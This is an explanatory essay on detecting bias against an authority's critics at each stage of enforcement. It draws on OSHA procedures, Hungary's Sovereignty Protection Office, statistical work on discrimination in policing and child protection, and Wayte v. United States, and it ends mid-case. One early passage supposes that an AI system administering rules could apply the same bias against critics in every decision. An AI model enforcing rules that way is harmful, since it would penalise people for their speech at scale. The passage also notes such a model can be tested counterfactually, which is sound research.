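# Finding bias against critics at each stage of enforcement: selection, investigation, penalty, processing time and appeal

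## The stages of enforcement and what a disparity means at each

Selective enforcement means applying a valid rule to some of the people who break it and not others, for a reason the law does not allow. When the reason is that someone has criticised the authority, the rule may be an ordinary one, such as a tax code or a fire regulation, and each decision may look lawful when read alone. Choosing whom to check is not in itself a sign of abuse, since hardly any regulator can check everyone under its rules. Finding out whether an authority singles out its critics therefore requires looking for patterns across many cases, and these patterns can differ between stages of enforcement.

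Political scientists and human-rights organisations treat biased enforcement against critics as a mark of authoritarian government. *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026), Bright Line Watch's survey of US political scientists and the public, includes among its 35 democratic principles that governments do not use their agencies against political opponents. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) lists investigations and criminal charges against perceived opponents among the key US developments of 2025. People disagree about whether such bias is occurring. Bright Line Watch found that between September 2025 and early 2026, Republicans' ratings of the US on that principle improved significantly, while experts' ratings did not change significantly. The same bias could arise in an AI system that administers rules. In a human agency, different people choose whom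 to inspect and how much to fine, and an outside body may hear the appeal, whereas copies of one model could make all of those decisions with the same bias each time. However, a model can also be tested in ways no human office would tolerate, such as having it decide one file twice with only the subject's history of criticism changed.

### One case from selection to appeal

Suppose the owner of a US roofing contractor with 20 employees published an article last year attacking the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The contractor belongs to the pool of employers that OSHA could properly inspect. This pool doesn't include all employers, because Congress restricts enforcement against small farms and against small firms in low-hazard industries.

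The director of the local area office schedules inspections. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the agency's guide for its staff, puts imminent danger first, then deaths and catastrophes, then complaints and referrals, and last "programmed" inspections, which OSHA schedules by neutral criteria. For construction, the national office sends each area office a randomly selected list of projects. If the contractor's site is on that list, the owner's article probably didn't influence the selection. The article could, however, have influenced a complaint inspection, because somebody chose to complain and somebody in the office judged that the complaint deserved a visit, which not all complaints do. The director may also depart from the priority order if the departure is justifiable and documented in the case file.

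A compliance officer then inspects the whole site, part of it, or only the records. The inspection can take a morning or many days. OSHA can also subpoena documents and testimony.

If the officer finds a violation, the agency proposes a penalty. Under the penalty chapter of OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, officials rate how severe an injury the violation could cause and how probable that injury is. The two ratings determine the violation's gravity (high, moderate or low), which sets the base penalty. The agency can then take off up to 70% for a small workforce and up to 25% for good faith, and can add or subtract 20% for the employer's history. With 20 employees, the contractor qualifies for the full size reduction, so a base penalty of 10,000 dollars would fall to 3,000 before the other adjustments. The area director may withhold that reduction, which would more than triple the penalty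 for the same violation. The manual lists acceptable grounds for withholding it, such as a death or unpaid earlier penalties. Any other ground needs approval from the regional administrator or a designee, and the case file must explain the decision either way.

OSHA only proposes the penalty. If the employer contests it, a separate body, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, assesses it. Before the commission rules, the employer can ask for an informal conference or settle, and afterward the case may go to a federal court. Each step takes time, and a year of waiting can hurt a small firm more than the fine.

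OSHA's *Inspection Detail Definitions* lists what the agency records about each inspection. Most of the natural measures of unequal treatment come from those fields.

| Stage | Who decides | What the agency records | Natural measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Area director | Reason for the inspection, opening date | Share of the pool selected |
| Investigation | Compliance officer | Scope, hours spent, employees covered | Hours or demands per case |
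| Penalty | Area director, sometimes with regional approval | Type of violation, standard cited, initial penalty | Penalty for like violations |
| Appeal | Review Commission, then the courts | Contest date, settlement or court action, current penalty | Share of appealed decisions reversed |
| Processing time (all stages) | All of the above | Dates of opening, citation, contest and closing | Days to each decision |

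OSHA's records begin with an inspection, so they omit employers the agency passed over, and calculating the share selected requires a separate estimate of the pool. No field counts requests for documents, but hours spent are a rough substitute. The current penalty may reflect a settlement, so the initial penalty is a better guide to what the agency wanted. OSHA's totals also exclude violations deleted through settlement or court action, so an employer who successfully contested a violation looks the same in the totals as one never cited for it.

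"Like violations" must also be violations under the same policy. OSHA revised its penalty chapter in July 2025. The memorandum *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (Gilmore, 2026) then kept the 2025 amounts for 2026 but changed the minimums. If a critic fined in 2024 is compared with another employer fined in 2026, the difference may come from the change in policy rather than bias.

### When a difference is unwarranted

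Suppose OSHA inspected 26% of the employers who had criticised it and 18% of a comparison group of employers who were under the same rules but had not criticised it. This difference in outcome is a disparity whatever its cause, and the cause may be innocent. If 40% of the critics and 20% of the others were breaking safety rules, an agency that inspected half of all violators and a tenth of everyone else, without considering their opinions, would produce exactly these figures.

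An unwarranted disparity is the difference that remains between critics and others whose conduct is the same in the respects the law cares about. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, gave the idea a precise form. They studied child protection in Michigan, where hotline screeners decide which reports of maltreatment go forward and investigators decide whether to place a child in foster care. Their groups were Black and white children. They compared how often officials acted on children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. With critics in place of Black children and rule-breaking in place of maltreatment, the definition for the selection stage reads:

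$$\Delta_v = P(S=1 \mid \text{critic}, V=v) - P(S=1 \mid \text{comparison}, V=v)$$

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,\Delta_0 + p\,\Delta_1$$

Here $S=1$ means the authority selects the employer, $V$ is 1 if the employer is breaking the rule and 0 if not, and $p$ is the share of rule-breakers in the whole pool. In the example above, $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_1$ are both zero, and the entire 8-point gap is warranted.

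The error can run the other way too. Say that critics know they have enemies and are careful, so that only 10% of them break the rules, against 40% of the comparison group. The agency inspects 80% of the rule-breaking critics and 20% of the compliant ones, while it keeps to a half and a tenth for everyone else. Both groups end up with an inspection rate of 26%. The raw disparity is nil, yet a compliant critic is twice as likely to face an inspection as a compliant employer in the comparison group, and if critics are a small part of the pool, $\Delta$ comes to about 18 points. (Selection effects and Simpson's paradox can mislead in similar ways.)

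Statistical controls do not always fix this. In Michigan, child protection screeners forwarded calls about Black children 5 percentage points more often than calls about white children with the same potential for maltreatment. A conventional comparison with controls gave a gap of 3.7 points. The method behind the first estimate can also be used to study critics, but the size of a racial gap in child protection does not predict how a regulator treats people who attack it in print.

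The transfer also raises a practical problem. Baron and colleagues could observe outcomes for children the agency left at home, and had to estimate the risk for those it removed. A safety regulator has the opposite problem, because it learns about violations mainly where it inspects, and $V$ is unknown for employers it never visited.

The legally relevant factors change from stage to stage. Selection depends mostly on the hazard, while the penalty depends on gravity, size, good faith and history. History complicates the search for bias because earlier enforcement produces it. OSHA allows a 20% reduction for an employer it has never inspected, and may add 20% for one with a final citation for a serious, high-gravity violation in the past five years. If the agency has inspected critics more often for years, they will have citations on file that equally careless employers have escaped. At the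 next violation, with no other adjustments, a critic with such a citation can pay 120% of the base amount while a never-inspected employer pays 80%, even though the area director has applied the same rule evenly to both. A researcher who controls for history will find no gap in penalties. That may be the right answer for the penalty decision alone, but it is wrong for the treatment of critics as a whole. Baron and colleagues warn against controlling for a channel through which the discrimination works, a mistake they call included variables bias.

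Their measure also includes indirect discrimination, which works through traits associated with group membership. For example, an agency that inspected every organisation with foreign funding might burden critics heavily without ever asking who had criticised it. An unwarranted disparity is therefore a difference in outcomes, and showing motive requires separate evidence.

### Why an authority may prefer the stages outsiders see least

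Penalties are easier to examine from outside than inspections. A penalty comes with a citation, a legal basis and an amount, and the employer can appeal it to another body. When an inspection ends without a citation, the employer has nothing to contest, even though it has lost working days and perhaps paid a lawyer. An authority that wanted to burden critics would therefore have reason to do so through inspections, and then either not fine them or fine them the same as other employers.

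Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office was close to a pure case of investigation without penalty. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026), the previous Fidesz government created it to target independent journalists, civil society organisations and academics who received foreign funding. It could compel information and publish reports, with no judicial remedy, according to Mertek Media Monitor and the Rule of Law Lab's *The Repression of Independent Media in Hungary, 2010–2025* (2026). In June 2024 the office opened an investigation of Átlátszó, an investigative news outlet, and demanded its bank statements, contracts and ledgers. It concluded that the outlet served foreign interests. The office could not impose sanctions, according to *Peter Magyar a desființat Oficiul pentru Apărarea Suveranităţii, organizație creată de Orban*, a report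 by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, so a study of its penalties would have found no disparity between critics and others.

The office published its accusations, however, and the publicity did much of the harm. Courts did not routinely review the accusations, and Átlátszó had to sue for defamation afterwards (it won at first instance). Other practices in Hungary were less visible. Officials kept independent reporters out of press conferences by citing "limited capacity" or by leaving them off accreditation lists. Mertek Media Monitor and the Rule of Law Lab note that officials rarely formalised these exclusions. Without a formal decision, there is no record of an exclusion to count.

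This evidence illustrates mechanisms well but gives little information about rates. The report collects incidents involving independent outlets, sometimes with footage of empty space or government-friendly media inside the room, but it does not calculate how often comparable pro-government outlets were treated the same way. The office's abolition does not settle the matter either, because it was a political judgement, probably a sound one, and no court reached it by comparing cases. Parliament voted for abolition by 135 to 44 on 30 June 2026, and the law states that the office served "political intentions and interests", according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026). The governing party had campaigned on closing the office.

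### Who counts as a critic

For measurement, a critic is a person or organisation that publicly opposed the authority before the case began. The date matters because an employer who has just paid a large fine is likely to criticise the agency. If a researcher searches the news for everyone who ever attacked OSHA, the list will include many employers OSHA had already fined, and critics will appear over-punished even if the agency knew nothing of their criticism. Átlátszó's lawsuit was public opposition too, but it came after the investigation, so only what the outlet published earlier can make it a critic in that case.

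The date for classifying people as critics is hard to choose. OSHA's opening date marks the start of the inspection, but the decision to inspect came earlier, possibly in response to a complaint, so the earliest event connected with the case is a safer cut-off. Long conflicts are harder because pressure in one round can help to create the critics of the next. In Hungary, according to Mertek Media Monitor and the Rule of Law Lab, journalists who had left politically captured newsrooms founded many of the independent outlets. One solution is to classify everyone once, at a date before the first round, and follow them from there, tracing new organisations back to their founders.

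Critics may also attract attention that has nothing to do with the authority. They are better known and they have enemies, and enemies file complaints. Since OSHA ranks complaints above programmed inspections, a critic with many enemies will see more inspectors even if the agency is scrupulous. Baron and colleagues met the same problem with people who report suspected maltreatment, and placed any bias among them outside the agency's own decisions, because most reporters do not work for it. The agency's choice of which complaints to pursue still belongs to the agency. A Hungarian figure shows how easily the two get mixed up. By 2023 a third of 34 independent outlets had faced abusive lawsuits under data-protection law. The report defines such suits as ones that private parties bring, and it gives no rate for pro-government outlets, so the figure cannot serve as a measure of how the authorities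 chose their cases. (The state's part, on the report's account, was its failure to pass the exemption for journalism that EU law requires.)

Hungarian politicians and pro-government media called outlets "foreign agents" and "dollar media", so a researcher who used those labels to identify critics would be studying outlets already singled out. "Independent" does not necessarily mean critical either, since an independent outlet may rarely criticise anyone. Counting only public opponents as critics would also miss some people. The *Threat Tracker* from Protect Democracy, a US campaign group, describes federal agents visiting a private citizen at home in Rochester, New York, over an email he had sent. If the email was his only criticism, he would be placed in the comparison group.

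Random mistakes of this kind usually shrink the measured gap. If the true gap is 10 points, and one in five of the supposed critics never criticised anybody and received ordinary treatment, the data will show 8. Mistakes that depend on the outcome are more dangerous because they can create a gap where none exists. For example, news coverage of a fine can make the employer's old remarks easier to find, so fined employers are more likely to be classed as critics. Researchers should sort employers into critics and a comparison group before seeing which ones the authority pursued, and should search equally hard for remarks by employers in both groups.

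## How overall figures hide or create a disparity

Even if researchers classify every critic correctly, an average over all of an authority's cases can mislead them about the direction of any bias. The average depends on both how the authority treated each kind of case and how many of each kind it took up, and an authority that dislikes its critics may be biased in both.

### When harsher fines look lenient

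Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 critics and a comparison group of 9,000 other employers. In each group, 10% of employers commit a serious violation and another 40% commit a minor one. The agency selects half of the serious violators in each group, but it selects 40% of the minor violators among critics and 5% among the others. It fines critics 150 for a serious violation and 15 for a minor one, and it fines the others 100 and 10.

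| | Critics | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Serious violators | 100 | 900 |
| Serious cases selected | 50 | 450 |
| Minor violators | 400 | 3,600 |
| Minor cases selected | 160 | 180 |
| All cases | 210 | 630 |
| Total fines | 9,900 | 46,800 |
| Average fine per case | 47 | 74 |
| Average fine per employer overseen | 9.90 | 5.20 |

The agency fines critics 50% more than others for every comparable violation, yet critics' average fine is more than a third lower. About three-quarters of the critics' cases are minor, compared with 29% in the comparison group, because the agency pursued critics for minor violations that it ignored in others. The small fines from these cases lower the critics' average, so the bias in selection hides the bias in penalties.

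Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that appears in every subgroup reverses or disappears in the total. If the agency had selected 16% of the critics with minor violations instead of 40%, both groups' fines would have averaged about 74, and anyone who looked at average fines would have concluded that the agency was fair. If it had still selected 40% but charged everyone the same fines for violations of the same severity, the critics' average would have been 31, so a low average fine can itself be a sign of biased selection.

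To study penalties alone, a researcher can compare fines within each type of violation, or calculate what critics would have paid on average if their cases had the comparison group's mix of serious and minor violations. The second method gives an average fine of 111 for critics and 74 for the comparison group, which matches the 50% markup exactly.

The error can also make a lenient agency look harsh. An agency that fears bad publicity might pursue critics only over serious violations, but fine everyone the same amount for the same violation. It would have 50 cases against critics, with an average fine of 100, compared with 74 for everyone else. Critics could correctly complain that they pay about a third more per case, even though the agency has let all their minor violations pass.

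The last row of the table avoids these problems because it divides the fines by all the employers overseen, including those the agency never inspected. It shows that critics pay 4.70 more on average, though a further calculation is needed to separate the effect of selection from that of penalties. But an agency whose records begin with an inspection, as OSHA's do, does not record that denominator.

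### A gap that exists in neither office

Now take an authority with two regional offices. The lenient office sanctions 20% of the people whose files it handles, and the strict office sanctions 60%. Neither office pays any attention to criticism. However, 80% of critics' files go to the strict office, compared with 20% of everyone else's:

$$\text{critics: } 0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 52\%$$

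$$\text{others: } 0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 28\%$$

The authority as a whole sanctions critics almost twice as often, with no gap at all inside either office.

The classic real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when about 44% of male applicants and about 35% of female applicants were admitted. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined each department separately because departments made the decisions. Few departments showed a significant gap against women, and combining the departmental comparisons gave a small gap in women's favour. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

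Berkeley applicants chose their own departments. Bickel and colleagues thought that schooling and upbringing had steered women toward the crowded fields, a serious problem but one outside the admissions committees' control. People facing an enforcement authority rarely choose which office handles their file, so anyone using the two-office figures to conclude that the authority is fair first needs to know how the critics' files got to the strict office.

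Critics may be concentrated in the strict office because each office covers a region and most critics live in the capital, where that office is located. The 24-point gap then comes from geography, and comparing people within each office is the right way to test whether officials respond to criticism. It would still be worth asking why people in the capital face triple the risk. Alternatively, a head of enforcement may assign the files by hand and send critics to the office known for severity. In that case, the assignment is discriminatory and accounts for the whole 24-point gap, but a comparison within offices would leave out the evidence of it.

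Mixtures of the two are probably more common than either alone. Suppose the authority sends complex files to the strict office, and applying this rule honestly would have sent half of the critics' files there. The critics' sanction rate would then have been 40%, so 12 points of the 24-point gap reflect complexity and 12 reflect something else. To separate the two parts, a researcher has to examine the assignment as a separate decision and check whether equally complex files from critics and others went to the same office.

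### Controlling for too little and for too much

The two examples call for opposite remedies. In the fines example, the raw averages are misleading because they ignore the type of violation, which affects the fine and differs between the groups. Controlling for the type of violation addresses this omitted-variable bias. When a head of enforcement steers critics to the strict office, controlling for the office is a mistake because it introduces the included-variable bias that Baron and colleagues warned against.

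No statistical test on the authority's data can reliably distinguish the two, because the numbers in the two-office example would be the same whether geography or malice produced them. The researcher has to find out who determined the variable, when, and whether they could have known about the criticism. Controlling for an employer's industry and size is fairly safe, because these usually predate the case and the authority doesn't set them. But the authority partly determines which office handles the case, the hours an inspector spends, the number of violations cited and the employer's enforcement history.

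The gravity of a violation is difficult to control for. It belongs among the controls because the law ties the penalty to it, but at OSHA the agency's own officials rate it. Suppose that the agency in the earlier example now charges everyone 100 for a serious violation and 10 for a minor one, but its inspectors record 60 of the 160 critics' minor violations as serious. Those 60 employers each pay 90 too much, or 5,400 in total. A comparison that controls for recorded gravity shows no gap, because the penalty is the same for every violation with the same recorded gravity. The raw averages don't reveal the bias either, since critics pay 57 on average and the others 74. Someone outside the agency would have to grade the violations again, ideally from photographs and measurements with the employers' names removed.

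Analysts should therefore report results with and without each doubtful control. If the gap disappears after controlling for office, they should investigate how files were assigned before concluding that the gap was real or spurious.

### Records that begin with a stop

So far, the right controls have been enough to measure bias in the penalty. Controls alone cannot measure everything that critics lose, because the authority's own decisions determined which cases are on record. The resulting distortion is a selection effect. The most influential work on it concerns race and policing in the United States. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) asked what police records can reveal about the use of force against Black and Hispanic civilians compared with white civilians.

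Knox and colleagues start with the encounter, meaning any occasion when an officer sees a civilian. In some encounters, such as an assault in progress, the officer would stop anybody. In others, the officer would stop a minority civilian but let a white civilian pass in the same circumstances. In the rest, the officer would stop nobody. They assume that officers never stop a white civilian where they would let a minority civilian pass. Under this assumption, officers would have stopped the white civilians in police records whatever their race, but they stopped some of the minority civilians only because of their race.

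The first problem with this mixture is that the groups are no longer alike. If officers stop white people only for offenses like assault but stop minority people for anything, a larger share of the white people on record will have been doing something that provokes force. Officers may then appear harder on white civilians when they are not.

The second problem would remain even if every stop were equally serious. Suppose police stop a Black man only because he is Black, then push him against a wall. Comparing him with a white man who was also stopped gives the wrong answer, because police would not have stopped a white man in his place or used force on him. The records leave out people who were not stopped, and adding control variables to a regression does not supply the missing cases.

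Under their assumptions, Knox and colleagues derive a simple correction for the average effect on the minority civilians on record:

$$\text{effect} = \hat{\Delta} + \rho\,\bar{Y}_0$$

Here $\hat{\Delta}$ is the ordinary difference between the groups in the records, $\rho$ is the share of the minority group's stops that would not have happened to white civilians, and $\bar{Y}_0$ is the average outcome among stopped white civilians.

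The fines example satisfies the assumptions, so the correction applies. The agency selected 160 critics with minor violations. At the comparison group's rate of 5% it would have selected 20, so 140 of the critics' 210 cases exist only because of the criticism, and $\rho$ is two-thirds. The raw difference in average fines is −27.1. Adding two-thirds of the comparison group's average of 74.3 gives a corrected difference of 22.4. A direct count gives the same result. If the agency had treated these 210 critics like everyone else, they would have paid 5,200 in total instead of 9,900, a difference of 4,700, or 22.4 per case.

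Controlling for the type of violation, without the correction, gives 15.7. That is much better than −27.1, but it still leaves out 1,400 of the 4,700, which is the ordinary fine of 10 for each of the 140 critics who should never have had a case. For these critics, the comparison includes only the extra 5 they were fined for being critics.

Knox and colleagues applied their method to about 5 million pedestrian stops by the New York Police Department between 2003 and 2013, repeating part of a well-known study by the economist Roland Fryer. If officers had chosen whom to stop without regard to race, the records would imply that police handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race. Allowing for racial bias in the stops raised the estimate to about 56,000. Police used some kind of force against Black and Hispanic civilians almost 780,000 times, and the correction raised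 the share that the analysis attributed to discrimination from 10% to 39%. For Hispanic civilians, the conventional method had found only 0.4 extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, while the corrected estimate was at least 13.

The reliability of these figures depends mainly on $\rho$, which cannot be determined from the stop records because any value from zero to just below one could have produced them. For Black civilians, Knox and colleagues used 0.32, taken from earlier research that compared stops with previous arrests in each precinct. Another study, which used the share of stops that produced evidence of the suspected crime, implied a minimum of 0.34. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies used New York police data and could share its faults.

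Roughly three-quarters of the corrected 39% comes from adding stops that police would not have made if the person had been white, and only a quarter from what the records show officers doing after the stop. The figure therefore does not mean that officers were four times as biased in using force after a stop as earlier estimates suggested. A police chief who wanted to reduce it might do more by changing whom officers stop than by retraining them in the use of force.

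The warning about records also applies to critics, but critics differ from racial minorities in ways that make the New York numbers unusable for them. The method assumes that officials never go easier on the disfavoured group. This is doubtful for critics, since an agency may leave a newspaper owner alone to avoid bad publicity. If it does, the records can make later stages look harsher than they are, as they did with the agency that pursued critics only over serious violations. The method also assumes that critics and others behave alike once the analyst has controlled for what is on record, but people who expect scrutiny may take more care.

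### Whether a later stage can be studied alone

Other statisticians thought the warning went too far. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, argued that a researcher can measure bias in a second decision even if the first was badly biased. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads a police officer's report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. The prosecutor forms an impression of the person's race after the arrest. One can therefore imagine leaving the arrest as it was, changing only the race stated in the file, and seeing whether the prosecutor decides differently. The average of that difference over all the people arrested is the quantity they want:

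$$E[\,Y(\text{Black}) - Y(\text{white}) \mid \text{arrested}\,]$$

where $Y$ is the charging decision under each description. To estimate it from records they need a condition called subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, race must carry no further information about how the prosecutor would decide under either description. In practice, the researcher must have nearly everything that influenced the prosecutor. Whatever influenced the police officer can stay unknown.

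In a simulation, when the researcher had the officer's report, the estimates centred on the true amount of bias in charging, however much the simulated police discriminated in making arrests. Without the report, the estimates were too low, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value between 1% and 30% of the time. Gaebler and colleagues then examined 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county from 2013 to 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black arrestees and 50% of the white ones. After adjustment for the offence, criminal history and other details of the case, the charging rate for Black arrestees was 0.8 percentage points lower, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to 0.2. This is reasonable evidence against a large racial bias in charging in that county, provided the data captured what the prosecutors saw. It doesn't rule out bias by the police,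 because the method adjusts for everything in the case file, including any slant in the officers' reports.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo answered earlier drafts of this work in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020). They argued that in policing, assuming subset ignorability amounts to hoping that errors cancel. Even if an experiment randomly placed people of different races in identical encounters, the records would contain white people stopped for assault and minority people stopped for assault or jaywalking. If officers never stop a white person in an encounter where they would let a minority person go, subset ignorability holds only when they are as likely to use force on a jaywalker as on someone committing assault. If the encounters also differed by race to begin with, the bias from omitted variables would have to offset the bias from selection exactly. The underlying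 problem is that an officer's unrecorded suspicion can lead to both the stop and the force.

A small change to the fines example shows what this objection means for a regulator. Suppose one minor violation in twenty deserves a fine of 10 and the rest deserve 6, but the agency's records do not distinguish them. In the comparison group, the agency selects only the more serious violations, so everyone it fines pays 10. Among critics, it selects all 20 of the more serious violations and 140 of the milder ones, and it still charges critics 50% more than the violation deserves. Twenty critics therefore pay 15 and 140 pay 9, an average of 9.75. The records show critics paying slightly less on average than others for what looks like the same offence, and no control variable in the data will correct this.

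The two groups disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Knox and colleagues accept that the ordinary comparison works when nothing unrecorded affects both decisions, but they consider this unrealistic for police on the street. Gaebler and colleagues, in the revised version of their paper, concede that cases with a single decision-maker are hard and name police use of force in particular. Both positions fit the rule that the second decision can be studied alone when a different person makes it from a file that the researcher can also read.

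The two approaches also estimate different quantities. In the original fines example, Gaebler and colleagues' approach gives 15.7 per case, the extra amount critics paid because the official setting the fine treated them as critics. Knox and colleagues' approach gives 22.4, the extra amount they paid because anyone at the agency treated them as critics. Both figures are correct. A court reviewing one official's penalty decisions would probably want the first, while a critic deciding whether it is safe to publish an article would care about the second.

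OSHA's proposed penalties are a difficult case under this rule. The area director both schedules inspections and decides penalties, so the same hunch or grudge can affect both without showing in the file. The Review Commission works from a record, which puts it closer to the prosecutor. But a fair commission working from a slanted inspection report could still impose a penalty the critic would not otherwise have faced.

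### Estimating who could have been on record

Much of the difficulty would disappear if researchers knew how large a share of the pool the critics were. They would not even need to know the size of the pool. In the fines example, critics make up a quarter of the cases but only a tenth of the employers. The ratio of what the average critic pays to what the average employer in the comparison group pays, counting everyone the agency oversees, is

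$$\frac{47.1}{74.3} \times \frac{210/630}{1{,}000/9{,}000} = 0.63 \times 3 = 1.9$$

The first fraction comes from the records and makes critics look well treated. The second, which triples the result, compares the odds that a case involves a critic with the odds that an employer is a critic. A representative sample of the employer pool would be enough to estimate the odds that an employer is a critic. The calculation corrects only for who is on record, so if critics break more rules, some of the 1.9 will be warranted.

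Police forces have no list of everyone they could have arrested. The working paper *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* (Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst, 2025) estimates the racial makeup of this group by comparing officers who work the same areas at the same times. Some of these officers make far more arrests than others. An officer who arrests nearly everyone who could be arrested has little room to choose, so the people that officer arrests should resemble the whole group. Officers who make few arrests have more room to let people go, and if they are more willing to let white people go than Black people, the Black share of their arrests will be higher.

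The data covered 134,361 arrests and about 2.2 million shifts worked by just under 5,000 officers in Chicago from 2012 to 2015 and Seattle from 2019 to 2022. Goncalves and colleagues calculated how many arrests each officer made per shift, adjusting for area, time of day and period. They then used the racial composition of arrests by the most active officers as their estimate for everyone at risk of arrest.

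This step assumes that officers on the same assignment encounter the same potential arrestees, and that some officer at the top of the range would arrest anyone that any colleague would. These assumptions limit how much the composition of arrests can differ between officers, and a test of those limits did not reject the assumptions. The most active officers made a larger share of their arrests for less serious crimes, as would be expected if they also arrested people whom their colleagues would let go.

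Black civilians made up 56% of the people arrested but only about 49% of those at risk of arrest. A Black person at risk was about 30% more likely to be arrested than a non-Black person. That is enough to change the picture of what happened during arrests. Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of non-Black people, and the rate for Black people was 0.55 percentage points higher. The correction has the same form as the one from Knox and colleagues, except that the two shares now supply $\rho$:

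$$\rho = 1 - \frac{0.49}{0.51} \times \frac{0.44}{0.56} \approx 0.245$$

$$0.55 + 0.245 \times 2.3 \approx 1.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

The measured disparity doubles. About 70% of the corrected gap remained after Goncalves and colleagues accounted for gender, age and type of offence. They interpret this as a sign that discrimination by officers plays an important part. They note that the 1.1 points describe a difference in risk, and that attributing the remaining 70% to race requires the further assumption that the groups do not differ in any other relevant characteristic.

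This design improves on the New York analysis by estimating the missing quantity from the same officers and places instead of taking it from older research. The sizes of the two corrections can't be compared directly, because one concerns who gets stopped and the other who gets arrested. Goncalves and colleagues also applied their estimate to Fryer's results on police shootings, where he had found that police, if anything, shot Black people less often. If selection in his data was proportionally similar to selection in theirs, the correction shrank that gap toward zero but did not reverse it.

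A researcher could try the same approach on a regulator whose inspectors differ in strictness, by asking whether critics are a smaller share of the cases of inspectors who pursue everybody. But it would work badly in the situation people fear most, when the order to go after critics comes from the top. Even the strictest inspectors would follow the order, so critics would be overrepresented in every inspector's cases. The estimate of the pool would then contain the bias, and the correction would be too small. Goncalves and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent problem with discrimination that all officers practise, and offer evidence that it did not distort their estimate. But inspectors carrying out an instruction may not vary in their bias as police officers acting on their own prejudices probably do.

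There may also be too few critics to compare how inspectors treat them. Black civilians were about half of those at risk of arrest in the two cities, but if critics are 1% of employers, an inspector with 200 cases might have only two or three critics among them. Differences in how inspectors treat critics would then be mostly noise.

Regulators have one advantage over the police because many of them license or register the people they oversee. Knox and colleagues suggested that researchers use highway cameras to photograph passing cars and check which ones the police stopped, so that the data would include drivers the police ignored. A licensing authority already has an equivalent record in its register, so a researcher could follow every licence holder, including those never inspected.

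## Case selection: who is picked, and out of whom

A register of licence holders shows who could have been picked, but not why the authority opened a case on one licence holder and not another. Cases come in by several routes, and on most of them someone outside the enforcement office helps decide who is picked. Any of these routes can bring in a disproportionate number of critics, whether or not anyone at the authority intends it.

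### Routes into a caseload

Complaints are the most familiar way for a case to start, and a critic's enemies can file many of them even when the agency is unbiased. An agency that acts on half the complaints about critics but only one in twenty about everyone else is biased, yet every case in its files will have a genuine complaint behind it, just as in a fair agency's files. Researchers need the complaints each agency set aside to tell a biased agency from a fair one.

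Referrals from other agencies, legislators or ministers reflect the sender's choice of whom to examine. If the sender looked only at critics, an inspectorate will still burden critics even if it treats every referral alike. An official who wants to hide their role can also ask a colleague elsewhere to make the referral. Self-reports usually come from companies hoping for leniency, but people who break a law in protest often announce it, so a policy of acting on self-reports will catch them too.

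A risk score ranks people by how likely a check is to find a violation, and it can turn old bias into new cases. Suppose employers who are critics break the rules as often as other employers, but for years the agency inspected 20% of the critics and 10% of the others. Its files will hold twice as many violations per critic. If a programmer trains a model to predict who has a violation on file, and counts employers the agency never inspected as having no violations, the model will rate critics as twice as risky. This can happen even if the data has no field for criticism, as long as it includes something correlated with criticism, such as foreign funding or line of business. Inspections guided by these scores then add more violations to the critics' files.

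Keyword lists are cruder. Staff search names or documents for certain words and select whatever matches. The US tax agency did this when it used the names of political groups to choose which applications for tax exemption to review more closely. Sometimes an official simply decides to open a case. This route leaves the thinnest record, because the official may write down the reason only after making the choice.

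A researcher should therefore sort cases by how they began before comparing anything. If critics are overrepresented only in cases that began with a complaint, the researcher should look for complaints that officials didn't pursue. If critics are overrepresented in cases that officials opened on their own initiative, outsiders' grudges can't explain that excess.

### Wayte v. United States

The best-known American case on selecting critics for prosecution began with self-reports. In July 1980 President Carter ordered young men to register for a possible military draft. David Wayte, a 20-year-old student, wrote to the president and to the Selective Service System, which keeps the register, saying that he had not registered and never would. Six months later he wrote again to complain that he had heard nothing about the threatened prosecutions, and gave an address where the agency could reach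 him while he travelled the country encouraging resistance.

In July 1982 the agency put the number of men required to register at 9,039,000, of whom 8,365,000 had done so. It had no practical way to find most of the roughly 674,000 who had not, so it had adopted what it called passive enforcement, pursuing only men who had reported themselves or whom others had reported. It received more than 1,000 names this way. Over half came from third parties such as parents and neighbours, some of whom may have acted out of spite, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* (1984).

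The agency wrote to the men it could trace, warning them to register, and referred 286 who still had not registered to the Justice Department. Under what became known as the "beg" policy, prosecutors wrote to each man again, usually sent an FBI agent to talk to him, and dropped the matter if he registered. Thirteen men were under indictment when the trial court considered Wayte's case, and three more by March 1984. The other 270 or so had registered, were not required to, could not be found, or were still under investigation.

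Wayte argued that the government had picked vocal opponents out of 674,000 offenders because of what they said. He could show that officials had predicted in an internal memorandum that the defendants were likely to be "vocal proponents of nonregistration" or men with religious or moral objections. David Kline, the Justice Department lawyer in charge of draft enforcement, wrote in a draft letter that a quiet non-registrant was about as likely to be prosecuted as to be struck by lightning. The trial court ordered the government to hand over more documents and to let Edwin Meese, a senior adviser to President Reagan, testify. The government refused, and the court dismissed the indictment. An appeals court reversed the dismissal.

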